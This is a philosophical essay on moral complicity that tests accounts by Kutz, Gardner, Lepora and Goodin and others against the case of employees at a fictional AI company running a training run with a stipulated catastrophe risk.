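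In practice, replacement is usually partial. Venkatesh gives the example of carbon emissions under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy a limited number of permits to pollute. If you emit one tonne less, another firm may buy the spare permit, so total emissions probably fall by less than a tonne, but they may still fall a little. Similarly, a company that loses an engineer may take three months to replace her, and her successor may be slower.

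Suppose, for illustration, that the replacement would do 95% of the same work. Of the equal share of 53,000 expected deaths, 5%, or about 2,700, remain. If he would do 99.9% of the work, about 53 remain. To bring the number down to one, he would have to do all but about one part in 53,000 of the work. So being almost fully replaceable is a poor defence when the stakes are this high. The engineer needs to be fully replaceable and to have good grounds for believing that she is. These estimates of deaths are no more reliable than the equal share they start from.

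Where the replacement comes from also matters. Hiring him from a rival AI company leaves the rival short of an engineer. If only a limited number of people can do this work, an engineer who leaves the industry makes it one person smaller, even if her company replaces her within a week. She may therefore be almost entirely replaceable at her company but much less so in the industry as a whole. But if salaries are high enough to draw in people from banking or physics, her departure may make little difference to the industry either.

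### Effects in the other direction

Dividing responsibility equally would also assign the safety researcher 53,000 expected deaths, which is plainly wrong if she is any good at her job. Suppose her work lowers the risk from 2% to 1.99%, which reduces expected deaths by 800,000. If a replacement would have achieved 95% of that reduction, her taking the job still prevents 40,000 expected deaths.

Her work could instead raise the risk if it made the executives confident enough to train the next model a year earlier. Even if she lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, she may have beaten a more talented applicant who would have lowered it by 0.02. Her taking the job would then add 800,000 expected deaths. Nobody would call her complicit in wrongful risk imposition merely because she was the second-best candidate, particularly if she had no way of knowing it. So making the outcome worse than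 it would otherwise have been isn't enough for complicity.

### Blame without a difference

Making the outcome worse may not be necessary for complicity either. Nefsky thinks a torturer has some reason not to turn the dial even if he is the last of the thousand and the full harm is inevitable. Donohue's *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (2021) describes a student who tells her roommate that she plans to cheat in an exam. The roommate hopes she won't, but only nods along. The student would have cheated whatever the roommate said, yet Donohue thinks the roommate shares responsibility for the cheating. Many people would instead say that the roommate was a poor friend but that only the student was responsible for the cheating.

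In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) holds that a person must make a difference to be an accomplice. He thinks accomplices make that difference through principals, by affecting what the principals do. But he equates making a difference with contributing causally, whereas Katz argues that a person can contribute to an overdetermined harm without making a difference to it.

The cases at the fictional company are harder. Suppose the infrastructure engineer comes to believe that the training run is wrong but keeps her job for the money. She knows that an equally skilled applicant is ready to start tomorrow, so her staying has no expected effect on the risk. Suppose instead that the applicant is careless, and that his mistakes would raise the risk from 2% to 2.001%. By staying, she prevents 80,000 expected deaths, although she has never considered this.

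People who judge acts only by their effects can criticise her motives, but they have to approve of her staying. They have a good argument, since strangers would be worse off if she resigned to avoid doing wrong herself. Yet she is knowingly helping, for pay, to do something she thinks is wrong, and it seems strange that the carelessness of a man she has never met should clear her of all blame. If she does deserve some blame, it must come from a link to the company's wrong that doesn't depend on her making the outcome worse. The philosopher Christopher Kutz finds that link in her intention to do her part in what the people at the company do together.

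## Intentional participation

When no single person makes a difference to a harm, individual accountability seems to disappear. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book on complicity, Kutz (2000) tries to restore it by looking at people's intentions when they act together.

### Doing one's part

In one of Kutz's examples, two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Explaining why the first friend is buying cheese requires mentioning the picnic, even though neither purchase is a picnic by itself. She has what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do her part in something a group does. Her part is the task she ought to perform if the group is to reach its goal. Her intention therefore includes both her own role and a goal she shares with others.

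Some philosophers set a much stricter test for collective action. Michael Bratman holds that two people share an intention only if each wants the other's intention to take effect. Kutz accepts that some activities are this close-knit, such as a walk in which two people match their pace and watch each other for hints about where to turn. But Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, explains that Kutz wants a looser test because a strict one would excuse too many people. For example, crime syndicates deliberately keep their members ignorant of one another's roles, and employees often say they are just doing their jobs.

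On the looser test, people act collectively when each intends to do a part and their goals overlap, meaning that some outcome would satisfy all of them. At the fictional company, one engineer may want the next model to cure diseases while another wants it to outperform a rival's model. A model that did both would satisfy each engineer, so their goals overlap even if they have never met.

Kutz then states his Complicity Principle, which has two parts. The basis of a person's accountability for what others do is her intentional participation "in the wrong they do or harm they cause". The object of her accountability is everything the participants do together, however little difference she made. The friend who bought the cheese is the sole author of that purchase, but she is also an author of the picnic, because she can say "we did it".

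Kutz's principle conflicts with two common-sense principles that Pauer-Studer sets out in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. According to the Individual Difference Principle, I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to whether it happened. According to the Control Principle, I am accountable only for events I control. Kutz tests both on the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. He says so many bombers took part that none of them made a difference to the destruction or controlled it. One may doubt this, since a single bomb can kill a family that the others would have missed. But if Kutz is right, no bomber is accountable for the destruction of the city under either principle, whereas under his own every bomber is, because each meant to take part in it.

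Kutz's most ambitious explanation of why my intention makes me answerable for what you do is that, when our intentions overlap, your actions express my will as well as yours. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, finds this too vague. If thirty people believe that it is raining in Seattle, their beliefs have the same content, but one person's belief doesn't express another's. One could answer that the believers aren't counting on each other for anything, whereas a friend who brings cheese to a picnic is counting on somebody else to bring the wine. That answer works for the picnic, but less well for Atenasio's baker, who supplies bread to the bomber crews and thinks of it as his contribution to destroying Dresden. He has never met the pilots and has no authority over them. It seems right to blame him for helping, but it is harder to see why he should answer for the whole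 raid.

Kutz also appeals to the victims, whose experience is dominated by their suffering rather than by the size of anyone's share in causing it. Atenasio replies that a victim might, without contradiction, want only the planners to answer for that suffering. So Kutz gives good reasons to think taking part matters, but weaker reasons to hold every participant accountable for the whole.

### Does taking a job count?

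Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, points out that the hard cases for Kutz are those where it is unclear whether someone is an intentional participant. Everyone drives too fast on the Washington Beltway, and at least one person a day dies there, but the drivers never joined anything. An AI employee has joined a formal organisation. She applied for her job, signed a contract and accepts tasks from colleagues who did the same, so she is plainly participating in something.

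The contract does not specify what that something is. One could say the staff are building a model, winning a market, or imposing a risk on the world. The infrastructure engineer intends the training run to succeed but may not care who wins the market, while the product engineer cares about that a great deal. Neither would say that her aim is to endanger people.

Kutz faces the same difficulty with an engineer who designs control modules at a company that makes land mines, among other products. The engineer intends the company's goal if we describe him as helping to produce whatever the company sells, but not if we describe him as helping to sell mines for wars in poor countries. Kutz holds him accountable anyway, though less so than the vice-president who sells the mines. Pauer-Studer adds that we can hardly let the accused choose the description, since everyone would choose a flattering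 one. But we can't simply let the accuser choose either, since an accuser could describe even the person who waters the office plants as helping to endanger humanity.

The training run seems the best candidate for the collective act at the fictional company, because it is what the engineers' daily tasks serve and what puts people at risk. The staff can share the goal of producing the model even if they disagree about why it is worth having.

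Kutz's overlap test makes this goal very easy to share. A model that reliably did what people intended would satisfy both the executives and the safety researcher, so their goals overlap, even though she would be just as happy if the company cancelled the run. It would also satisfy a demonstrator outside the building who only wants the model to be harmless. The demonstrator is not a participant, however, because she performs no part. The safety researcher does perform one, but whether it contributes to the run or restrains it depends on how the company uses her work.

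### A danger that nobody wants

The Dresden bombers meant to destroy a city, but nobody at the fictional company means to cause a catastrophe. Even its greediest executive would prefer the same model without the 2% risk. The catastrophe would be a side effect that the company foresees as possible but doesn't want, either as an end or as a means. An employee could therefore accept everything Kutz says about Dresden and deny that it applies to her.

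The infrastructure engineer might say that she is in the same position as a motorist, and some of what Kutz says would support her. He holds that motorists are not intentional participants in a collective act of pollution, because nobody aims to damage the climate. He treats environmental harm, helping with a wrong without meaning to promote it, and acting jointly on purpose as three separate cases.

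But the company's staff, unlike motorists, share a common project. A closer comparison is another of Kutz's examples, an engineer who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. Nobody at the firm wants customers to burn to death, and the fires don't help sales. Still, the people there are working together to put this car on the road, and that endangers the customers.

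A taxi driver who jumps a rising bridge to save five minutes doesn't want a crash, but he wrongs his passengers because he knowingly exposes them to the risk of one for a poor reason. It would be very strange if several people could escape blame for such a thing by doing it together. So a group does wrong if it trains a model it knows is dangerous and the benefits don't justify the danger, whatever the group's goal is. Kutz holds participants accountable for the wrong they do together, which can extend beyond their shared goal.

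Whether his principle reaches this far depends on what it means to participate intentionally in a wrong. It could mean that the participant must aim at the wrong, which would clear almost everyone who works on AI. Or it could mean that she must intend to take part in something that is in fact wrong. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man who doesn't know that a plank is oak saws the plank intentionally, but he doesn't intentionally saw oak. An employee who has never heard of the risk resembles him. The infrastructure engineer has read the estimate, so she can't say that she didn't know about the risk, only that she didn't care about it.

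Which side effects a participant shares in depends on what she joined as well as what she knew. Suppose the two friends plan a barbecue for their picnic during a drought, both knowing about the fire warning, and the barbecue sets the hillside alight. The one who bought the cheese seems to share the blame, though nobody wanted a fire and she never touched a match, because the barbecue was part of the plan she joined. She wouldn't share it if her friend had secretly brought fireworks and started the fire with those. Likewise, if the company's finance chief bribes a tax inspector, the infrastructure engineer isn't complicit in that merely because she keeps the chips running. The risk from the training run is different because it comes from what she is working on.

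This suggests amending Kutz's account. A participant shares in an unintended wrong when she intends to do her part in a project, the wrong comes from carrying out the project as planned, and she knows about the danger.

Even if the product engineer suspects that the 2% estimate is too high and believes the true figure is 1%, she is knowingly helping to impose a 1% risk. At a real company, where no estimate is stipulated to be correct, an employee could honestly think the danger is negligible. She wouldn't then be knowingly helping to impose a serious risk, but she might still be at fault for how she reached that opinion, particularly if she avoided reading anything that could have changed it.

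Another possible defence is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect is easier to justify than causing the same harm on purpose. This may well put an AI employee in a better position than a bomber. But the doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the accompanying good is large enough, and the company does wrong only if the benefits do not justify the risk. An employee who uses the doctrine to clear herself is therefore arguing that the company did no wrong.

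### Knowledge without a shared goal

If knowing about a side effect can go so far towards making someone complicit, a shared goal may not be needed, and Lawson drops that requirement. On his version of the principle, a person answers for what others do if she *knowingly* adds to a harm that all their contributions together produce. He wants to include the motorists because he thinks the victims of climate change have suffered a wrong that no other kind of principle can trace back to individuals. His version also removes the difficulty about AI, since the infrastructure engineer knows about the risk and contributes to the run.

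The trouble is that many other people do too. The chip manufacturer and the electricity supplier may both know about the 2% estimate. A teacher who has read about it and pays for the company's chatbot to plan her lessons would also be complicit. Lawson's answer is that remote contributors bear very little blame, and that ordinary circumstances can justify what they do. For example, a shipping clerk at the mine company may have a family to support and few other jobs to choose from.

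Lawson measures remoteness by how far a person's work commits her to treating the collective outcome as if it were worth pursuing for its own sake. The mine company's vice-president has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are. The engineer has to make sure they explode. The clerk only has to get some packages to the right place in good order. This measure works for mines because the harm is so close to the product's purpose. It works badly for AI, because even the chief executive doesn't treat the risk of catastrophe as worth pursuing, and would gladly run the same company without it. By Lawson's measure, taken literally, he would have almost no responsibility for the risk.

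One could instead measure how committed each person is to the training run, which would make the chief executive a central participant again, but complicity would then once more depend on the shared project. The amended version of Kutz's account seems preferable because it treats knowledge of the danger as important without making every informed customer an accomplice.

### The employee who only wants the money

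Suppose the infrastructure engineer dislikes the company, thinks its mission statement is nonsense and stays only for the salary. Can she have a participatory intention if she wants none of what the others want?

In the dissertation that preceded his book, also called *Complicity*, Kutz complained that existing accounts of collective responsibility were modelled on whole-hearted commitment and so couldn't deal with the complicated psychology of real participants. One of his cases is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably end up in weapons. The US Defense Department pays for the research. When challenged, she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that we can't make sense of what she does there all day without supposing that she intends to further the larger project.

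This seems right about the infrastructure engineer too. When hardware fails, she decides which chips to restart first based on what the training run needs. Her salary explains why she has the job, but not why she restarts these chips rather than others. People intend the means to their ends as well as the ends themselves. A hired killer who cares only about his fee still intends to kill, and the engineer likewise intends the run to succeed because that is how she gets paid.

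The argument is weaker where a job makes sense without the project. An outside technician may service the cooling systems of forty data centres and treat them all alike. He could know exactly what one of them is for, yet his work would not require him to have the model in mind. On Kutz's account, he looks more like a facilitator of the project than a participant in it. Uncomfortably, a company could then reduce its employees' complicity by moving them to contractors and telling them less about what their work is for. The amended version has the same weakness, although a contractor whose tasks plainly depended on the training run would still be a participant.

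### Roles and the standards behind them

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. Some people are so good at rationalising that they can sincerely see their work as only the small task in front of them. Kutz wants them to count as complicit whatever they tell themselves, and she thinks that requires an appeal to norms.

She starts from the idea that some roles have a standard that defines success. A judge's work, for instance, aims at justice. You can't claim to be a judge while rejecting that standard, and if the institution you work for makes justice impossible, you can't coherently claim to be doing a judge's work there. So you can't use the role to defend yourself against a charge of complicity.

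Pauer-Studer's main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the internal courts of the SS. He took considerable personal risks to prosecute corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz on 2,000 counts of murder and persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. But he could do nothing about the mass extermination that his superiors had ordered. After the war he told an American interrogator that he had been investigating war crimes, just as the interrogator was. Pauer-Studer finds Morgen complicit because he served in the SS courts, not because he wanted the SS to commit its crimes. His attitude to the SS kept changing, so his intentions are a poor guide to his complicity. The only description of his work that would have cleared him was false because of the courts he served in.

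The same structure can help with the evaluator, although an AI company is nothing like the SS. Suppose she says that she isn't helping to impose a risk, because her job is to catch dangerous models. That job exists so that a bad result can stop a release, or at least delay it. She has a real defence if her results can change the decision, but if the executives would release the model whatever she found, her description of her role is false and she is supplying paperwork for a decision they have already made. An evaluator can apply this test to herself by looking at what happened the last time a model did badly.

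The account is less helpful with the infrastructure engineer who makes no claims for her role. If her work is judged by whether the computation runs reliably, nothing about the company undermines that standard, and she can coherently say that she is good at her job. Pauer-Studer could reply that a decent engineer also protects the public. But AI developers have no strong professional community to give that standard any force, and it would be odd if belonging to a profession with lower standards made them less complicit. An incoherent picture of one's own work is better understood as a failed defence than as what makes a person complicit.

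### Acting on someone's behalf

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, argues that authority can link a participant to a wrong that someone else commits. If you agree to act at my request in pursuit of a goal that I specify, I can become liable for what you foreseeably do in pursuing it, even if my request had no effect on you. In one of his cases, a villain collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin. The total is far more than the villain needs, so no single donation makes the murder possible. Each donor is still liable, because each accepted the villain's promise to use the money for that purpose and so authorized the villain to act on the donor's behalf.

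In his other, stranger case, a disabled man asks an acquaintance to clean his front yard. She later drives past the house without realising that it is his, can't stand the sight of the yard, and cleans it for her own satisfaction. In doing so, she recklessly damages a neighbour's orchids. Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable for the damage because he had made her his agent, although his request played no part in her decision. Many people will feel that he owes the neighbour nothing.

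The damage to the orchids was a side effect that nobody wanted, but the man is still liable for it because it was foreseeable. This reasoning could solve the problem of unintended catastrophe, though Bazargan-Forward leaves open how far authority can make us complicit in wrongs that we foresee but don't intend.

A bigger problem is that the company directs the engineer. On this view, it is easy to see why the company answers for what she does, but much harder to see why she answers for what the company does, since she would have to have authorised it in some way. A recruit who joined because the executives promised to build a certain kind of model might have done so, because she accepted their promise and could complain if they broke it, but the infrastructure engineer only accepted a promise of a salary. The view therefore seems to make idealists more complicit than people who came for the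 money, which is the opposite of what most of us would expect.

Bazargan-Forward can soften this a little. He treats authority as a matter of degree, stronger when the parties have a formal agreement and when more is at stake. A risk of global catastrophe makes the stakes very high, but employees' implicit understandings with their executives are very informal. He doesn't say how to weigh the stakes against the formality of the agreement.

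Atenasio also favours authorisation but would apply it more sparingly. He thinks people can tacitly authorise one another by joining a common plan, if they do so freely, know enough about it and make a substantial contribution. On this view, the baker is not responsible for the bombing of Dresden. Most of the 3,000 employees would probably answer only for their own contributions, though a chief scientist who helped to plan the run might also answer for what colleagues do.

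### Can an intention without effects make anyone liable?

A more basic objection comes from the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan holds that a soldier is liable to attack, meaning he has lost his right not to be attacked, if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat. Seth Lazar replies that many soldiers contribute almost nothing to the threat their side poses, while many civilians contribute as much by paying taxes. If a small contribution is enough for liability, far too many civilians are legitimate targets. If it isn't, too few soldiers are legitimate targets for anyone to fight even a just war permissibly. Bazargan-Forward, then writing as Saba Bazargan, used Kutz's account to try to escape this dilemma. He argued that an ineffective soldier is liable because he acts on an intention to play a soldier's role in an unjust war, an intention civilians generally don't have.

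He supported this with the case of a bank robbery in which the robbers plan to kill the witnesses. The lookout falls asleep, and the robbery succeeds without her. She contributes nothing, yet she seems to bear some liability for the murders. If killing her were the only way to save the witnesses, most people would probably consider it permissible.

Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, thinks the lookout contributed more than it first appears, because the other robbers presumably felt safer believing someone was keeping watch. He therefore changes the case so that everybody, including the lookout, knows for certain that she will be asleep throughout. Her presence now encourages nobody, and the robbery would go ahead in the same way if she stayed at home. Jensen finds it hard to believe that she is still liable to be killed. If we still blame her for something, he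 suggests, it is probably for not calling the police.

Jensen treats a firing squad in the same way. One of five shooters unknowingly has a practice round, and she seems as guilty as the others. But she has tried to kill someone, and she has created a situation in which anyone would reasonably expect her to do so. Jensen thinks our judgement of her would change completely if she had known that her rifle couldn't fire a bullet. He concludes that a participatory intention seriously incriminates someone only if they also contribute to the harm or the threat of it, or fail to prevent the harm.

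The best reply is that Jensen's changes remove the intention along with the effects. A woman who knows she will be asleep can't intend to do her part as a lookout, and one who knows her rifle is useless can't intend to help shoot the prisoner. They may wish the others well, but Kutz never said that wishing was enough. A fair test of his view would need someone who tries to do her part but has no effect. Lawson imagines a woman who does her best to help with the killing in a genocide and fails, while the others carry it out, and it is very hard to regard her as a bystander.

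Jensen could agree and say that she is guilty of an attempt, or of making the killings more likely. Both sides would then blame her, but only Kutz and Lawson would hold her accountable for the genocide itself. Jensen's argument also doesn't show that blame always requires an effect, because he is asking when we may kill someone, and that requires far more than blaming them does. Bazargan-Forward now concedes that ordinary causation explains most standard cases of complicity, and thinks we need authority mainly for overdetermined harms, such as the murder with too many donors.

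Few AI employees resemble the sleeping lookout, but an engineer would if she spent a year on a training method that the company abandoned before the training run began. She meant to do her part, but none of her work was used to train the model. If Jensen is right, she isn't seriously implicated in the training run unless her work encouraged the others or made the run more likely. The infrastructure engineer is in a different position because she kept the chips that trained the model running. Jensen's objection would help her only if being replaceable meant that she had caused nothing.

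## Causal contribution

The infrastructure engineer made a causal contribution by restarting the chips, even though someone else might have done it in her place. On causal accounts of complicity, such a contribution is what links an accomplice to a wrong, so people who contributed nothing aren't accomplices, whatever they intended.

### Acting through a principal

Gardner starts from the truism that each of us is responsible for our own actions. But some of my actions contribute to yours. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, he is the killer and I am not, because killing means causing a death other than through someone else's killing. Still, I caused him to kill, which is what Gardner means by saying that accomplices make their difference through principals. Boult recognises in *Epistemic Complicity* that one can accept this distinction between direct and indirect responsibility but doubt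 that causation explains it.

Gardner holds that help is not complicity if it has no effect on the principal. If you shout encouragement to a kidnapper who can't hear you, you may be doing wrong, but you aren't complicit in the kidnapping, just as you aren't a murderer if you try to kill someone and fail.

If a burglar uses your crowbar but would have got in without it, your contribution is harder to identify. Gardner compares this with an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer may well be right that total sales would be the same, but he can't offset his own sales against the competitor's sales he prevented, because he answers only for his own. He could justify his sales by pointing to the ones he prevented, but only if he went into the business in order to prevent them. Gardner calls the dealer's part in this "making a difference", but "causal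 contribution" is clearer, because the number of sales stays the same.

His argument helps with the case of the engineer whose careless replacement would have raised the risk. She can't justify staying by pointing to the replacement's carelessness, since she never considered it. We can be glad that she stayed, but that doesn't defend her helping with something she thought was wrong.

### Causing what would have happened anyway

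When several people do the same thing at once, it can be hard to tell whether any one person's act caused the outcome. Some legal theorists use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act.

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev push a parked car over a cliff, and any three of them could have done it. Anna, Ben and Carla's pushes were together enough to move the car, but they would not have been enough without Anna's, because two people are too weak. So Anna's push was a cause, even though the car would have gone over if she had stayed at home. The same reasoning applies to the other three. It doesn't apply to a passer-by who films them, because any set of actions that was enough with the filming was also enough without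 it.

The test also covers the twelve specialists of whom only ten were needed. Each belongs to some group of ten whose work was enough for the training run, so each helped cause it. The applicant who would have taken one of their jobs didn't help cause it, because he did no work on it.

The philosopher Björn Petersson thinks Kutz overlooked this possibility. Kutz argued that no Dresden bomber made a difference, and concluded that whatever makes the bombers accountable can't be causal. Petersson replies that this follows only if nobody can cause something that would have happened without them. One can reject that assumption, or keep a weaker version on which a cause must at least affect when or how the destruction happened, as each bomber did. He doesn't claim that everyone who has such an effect is a cause; that would include a mother whose letter happened to be in a pilot's pocket.

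Like Kutz, Petersson uses intentions to distinguish people acting together from people who merely act at the same time. But he thinks a participant shares responsibility for a harm only if she was causally involved in it. In one of his cases, the mother of a blind young neo-Nazi secretly swaps his swastika badges for cute ones. The son joins a violent demonstration and shares all the marchers' aims, but the sight of his badges reduces the violence. Petersson would blame him for trying, but not for the violence that still occurred. He argues that blame is supposed to make people regret what their choices led to, so it has little point if their choices played no part in the harm.

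He also notes that some groups of wrongdoers share no project. The fishermen who fished out the cod off Newfoundland weren't working together, and the stock would have collapsed even with one fewer trawler. If neither intentions nor causation can connect them to the collapse, nobody is responsible for it. This may matter for AI too, since the staff of rival companies don't share a project but may together produce a dangerous race.

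### Help in reserve

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) answers Gardner with cases of help that turns out to be unnecessary. A friend might give a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks, or wait nearby in case he can't manage alone. If nothing goes wrong, neither form of help contributes to the burglary, yet the law of complicity covers both. Kutz concludes that causation helps to justify holding accomplices liable in general, but that in a particular case it is enough that the help might have mattered.

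Kutz's main example is less convincing than the spare tools. After 2001, US government lawyers argued in memoranda that laws against torture did not protect many of the detainees American forces were interrogating. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened anyway, and some memoranda may have come after the interrogations they defended. But he also reports that the memoranda settled a dispute between government agencies and offered interrogators a possible defence in court. An interrogator who expects to have a defence has less reason to hold back, so Gardner could accept that the lawyers who wrote before the interrogations were accomplices.

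Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, include a similar condition in their definition of complicity: an accomplice's act must at least potentially contribute to the wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, explains that a contribution is potentially essential if some, but not all, of the ways the wrong might come about require it. For example, a back-up assassin waits in case the first assassin's gun jams, but she never fires because his shot kills the victim. If he never relied on her, she fails the NESS test, since his shot was enough without her. Lepora and Goodin hold that we should judge her part as it looked beforehand, when the murder might still have depended on her.

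On its own, a condition this weak would include almost everyone. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Causal Efficacy* takes two more conditions from their book. The act must not be involuntary or accidental, and the person must believe, or have been in a position to believe, that someone else is doing or planning wrong and that the act would contribute to it. These conditions exclude a motorist who causes a crash because her car happens to be another driver's favourite, but not a chip manufacturer that has read the company's 2% estimate, so a causal account has the same problem with suppliers as Lawson's.

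### Duties to people who are deciding

Donohue thinks people can be complicit even if they neither intend to take part in a wrong nor affect what happens. On her deliberative view, we have duties towards people who are deciding what to do. We should take care to speak accurately and to avoid confirming false beliefs, and we sometimes have to speak up. Someone who fails in such a duty regarding a particular wrong is complicit if the other person goes on to commit it.

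Suppose Albert asks you about breaking promises and you tell him there is nothing wrong with it. The next day he breaks his promise to Cindy. Donohue thinks Cindy may have a complaint against you even if Albert would have broken the promise anyway. If he had stolen from her instead, she would have no complaint against you, because your advice wasn't about theft. Similarly, an evaluator who tells the executives that her tests are more reliable than they are could be complicit in the training run even if nothing she said would have stopped it.

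One objection is that you are responsible only for the bad advice, and Albert for the broken promise. In reply, Donohue draws on Kant's claim that someone who lies to a murderer about where a victim is can be answerable for the death if the lie leads the murderer there. She accepts only a narrower version, in which you are answerable for the wrongs that your failure concerned. This is more plausible than Kant's claim, but it doesn't explain why you should be answerable for a wrong that your advice did nothing to bring about.

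Another difficulty is the getaway driver who tells the robber that robbery is wrong and then drives him to the bank anyway. She is plainly complicit. Donohue replies that by driving him, the driver acts as though the robbery were permissible, and so expresses that it is. But the driving is surely objectionable because it gets him to the bank. Donohue can concede this, because she presents a failure of deliberative duty as only one way of becoming complicit.

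### Responsibility for another person's free choice

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that someone else's free choice needn't reduce your responsibility at all. This challenges a defense an employee might give, that the executives must answer for training the model because they freely chose to do it. Blomberg compares two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead and Mouzone dies. In the first, Stringer shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed.

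Blomberg argues that we directly control only our decisions and bodily movements, and that we are responsible for anything further because those movements cause it in a way we intended or foresaw. Stringer moves his finger in the first case and his tongue in the second. Both movements lead to Mouzone's death as he intended, so he is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar is fully to blame too. Blomberg can agree with Gardner that only Omar killed Mouzone in the second case, because who did something and who is responsible for it are different questions.

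If Blomberg is right, a chief scientist who talks hesitant executives into the training run can't defend herself by saying they made the decision. But Stringer wants a death, whereas she wants a useful model and is at worst reckless about the danger. Blomberg thinks recklessness probably brings less than full blame. Most employees have no influence on the decision and only help to carry it out, so his argument makes little difference to them.

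### Three engineers

Three engineers at the fictional company can help us choose between these accounts. All three have read the 2% estimate and work willingly, and we can suppose that the training run is wrong. The first spends a year on a training method that the company then abandons. The second is on call throughout the run in case the automatic repair systems fail, but they never do. The third writes data-preparation code that the company uses in training the final model.

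| Engineer | Participation | Actual contribution | Potential contribution | Deliberative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled project | Complicit | Not complicit, unless her work helped or encouraged colleagues | Complicit, if the run might have depended on her method | Complicit, if she failed in a duty to the people deciding |
| On call, never needed | Complicit | Complicit only if the company relied on having her there | Complicit | Complicit, on the same condition |
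| Code used in the model | Complicit | Complicit | Complicit | Complicit, on the same condition |

The deliberative verdict is the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on what happens to anyone's work. This is hard to accept in the third engineer's case. If she argues against the run at every meeting and then hands over her code, she seems to have met her duty to the people deciding, so any complicity would come from handing over the code. Donohue could say that the engineer's work still conveys approval, but her colleagues would hardly think so after those meetings.

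The participation view's verdict on the first engineer is difficult to accept. She would have to answer for everything the participants did in the training run, although they used nothing of hers. She certainly meant to help, but it seems more accurate to blame her for trying to help than for what they did.

Requiring an actual contribution for complicity gives the right verdict in some cases but an awkward one when two engineers take alternate nights on call. Suppose a machine breaks down on Tuesday and the engineer on duty restarts it, but nothing breaks on Wednesday. It would be odd if only Tuesday's engineer were complicit, since both made themselves available for the same purpose. A company is unlikely to start an expensive training run without someone on call, so both probably contributed by making it safe to begin. But that explanation fails if the company had more cover than it needed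 and would have gone ahead without either of them.

Whether the first engineer made a potential contribution depends on when we ask. At the start of the year, the run might have depended on her method, but by the time it began, it no longer could. She resembles a back-up assassin sent home by the gang the day before the murder. We can blame her for joining the plot, but it is a stretch to call her complicit in a killing she was no longer available to carry out. The second engineer is more like a back-up assassin who is still in position when the first one fires.

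It therefore seems best to say that the second and third engineers are complicit in the training run and the first is not. We can get this result by adding a condition to the amended version of Kutz's account: an employee who knowingly does her part is complicit only if her help contributes to the wrong, or is available to contribute while it takes place. This makes the first engineer lucky, since she worked as willingly as the third and escaped complicity only because managers preferred another method. But she can still be just as much to blame for what she tried to do.

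Participation and causal accounts differ mainly on unusual cases like hers. They agree about the third engineer, and most employees of frontier AI companies are more like her than like the other two. These employees know what the company is making and do their part, and the company uses what they produce. It doesn't matter on either kind of account that someone else could have written the same code, or that an AI model wrote it and the engineer only approved it.

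## Kinds and degrees of complicity

If every employee who knowingly does her part in the training run is complicit, then so are both the chief scientist who designed it and a recruit who fixed one bug in its code. Few people would blame them equally. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity comes in degrees, and that the word lumps together several different ways of being involved in someone else's wrong.

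Lepora and Goodin's book starts from an experience Lepora had as a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières. As the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013) recounts, a young soldier in a war-torn country asked her whether he should use condoms when he committed rape, and she said yes. A plain yes or no seems inadequate to the question of whether her answer made her complicit in any rape that followed, which is why she and Goodin wanted finer distinctions.

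### Robbers, helpers and bystanders

They mainly distinguish people by how their acts relate to the principal wrong. Besides co-principals, there are contributors, who help cause the wrong or might have helped cause it, and non-contributors, who have some connection with the wrongdoer but do nothing that affects the wrong. The table uses a bank robbery to illustrate the forms that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists.

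| Form | What it involves | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | Same plan, same acts | Two robbers threaten the tellers together | Co-principal |
| Co-operation | Shared plan, different acts | One robber holds the gun and another drives | Co-principal |
| Conspiracy | Making the plan together | The gang meets to plan the robbery | Co-principal |
| Collusion | Planning in secret | A guard secretly arranges to let the gang in | Co-principal |
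| Collaboration | Going along with the wrongdoer's plan | The manager opens the vault at gunpoint | Contributor |
| Complicity simpliciter | Any other knowing contribution | A clerk sells the floor plan | Contributor |
| Connivance | Tacitly assenting | A caretaker sees the gang and looks away | Either contributor or non-contributor |
| Condoning | Forgiving the wrong | A brother tells a robber not to feel bad about it | Either |
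| Consorting | Keeping close company | A friend spends his evenings with the gang | Either |
| Contiguity | Being physically close | A lodger lives above the gang's hideout | Either |

The last four forms count as complicity only when they have some effect. If the gang would have robbed the bank whatever the caretaker did, he is an unsavoury bystander. But if they come back next month because they know he won't report them, he has contributed to the second robbery.

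Real events are harder to classify. More than two million people fled Rwanda during and after the 1994 genocide. The army that had carried out the genocide took control of refugee camps and used the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin treat the army's leaders as co-principals in this abuse, along with radio journalists who approved of the plan and shaped their broadcasts to help it succeed. Zaire's government let the army bring heavy weapons across the border, which made it a collaborator. The aid organisations never went along with the army's plan, but they knew the army would divert some of their supplies, so they were complicit simpliciter.

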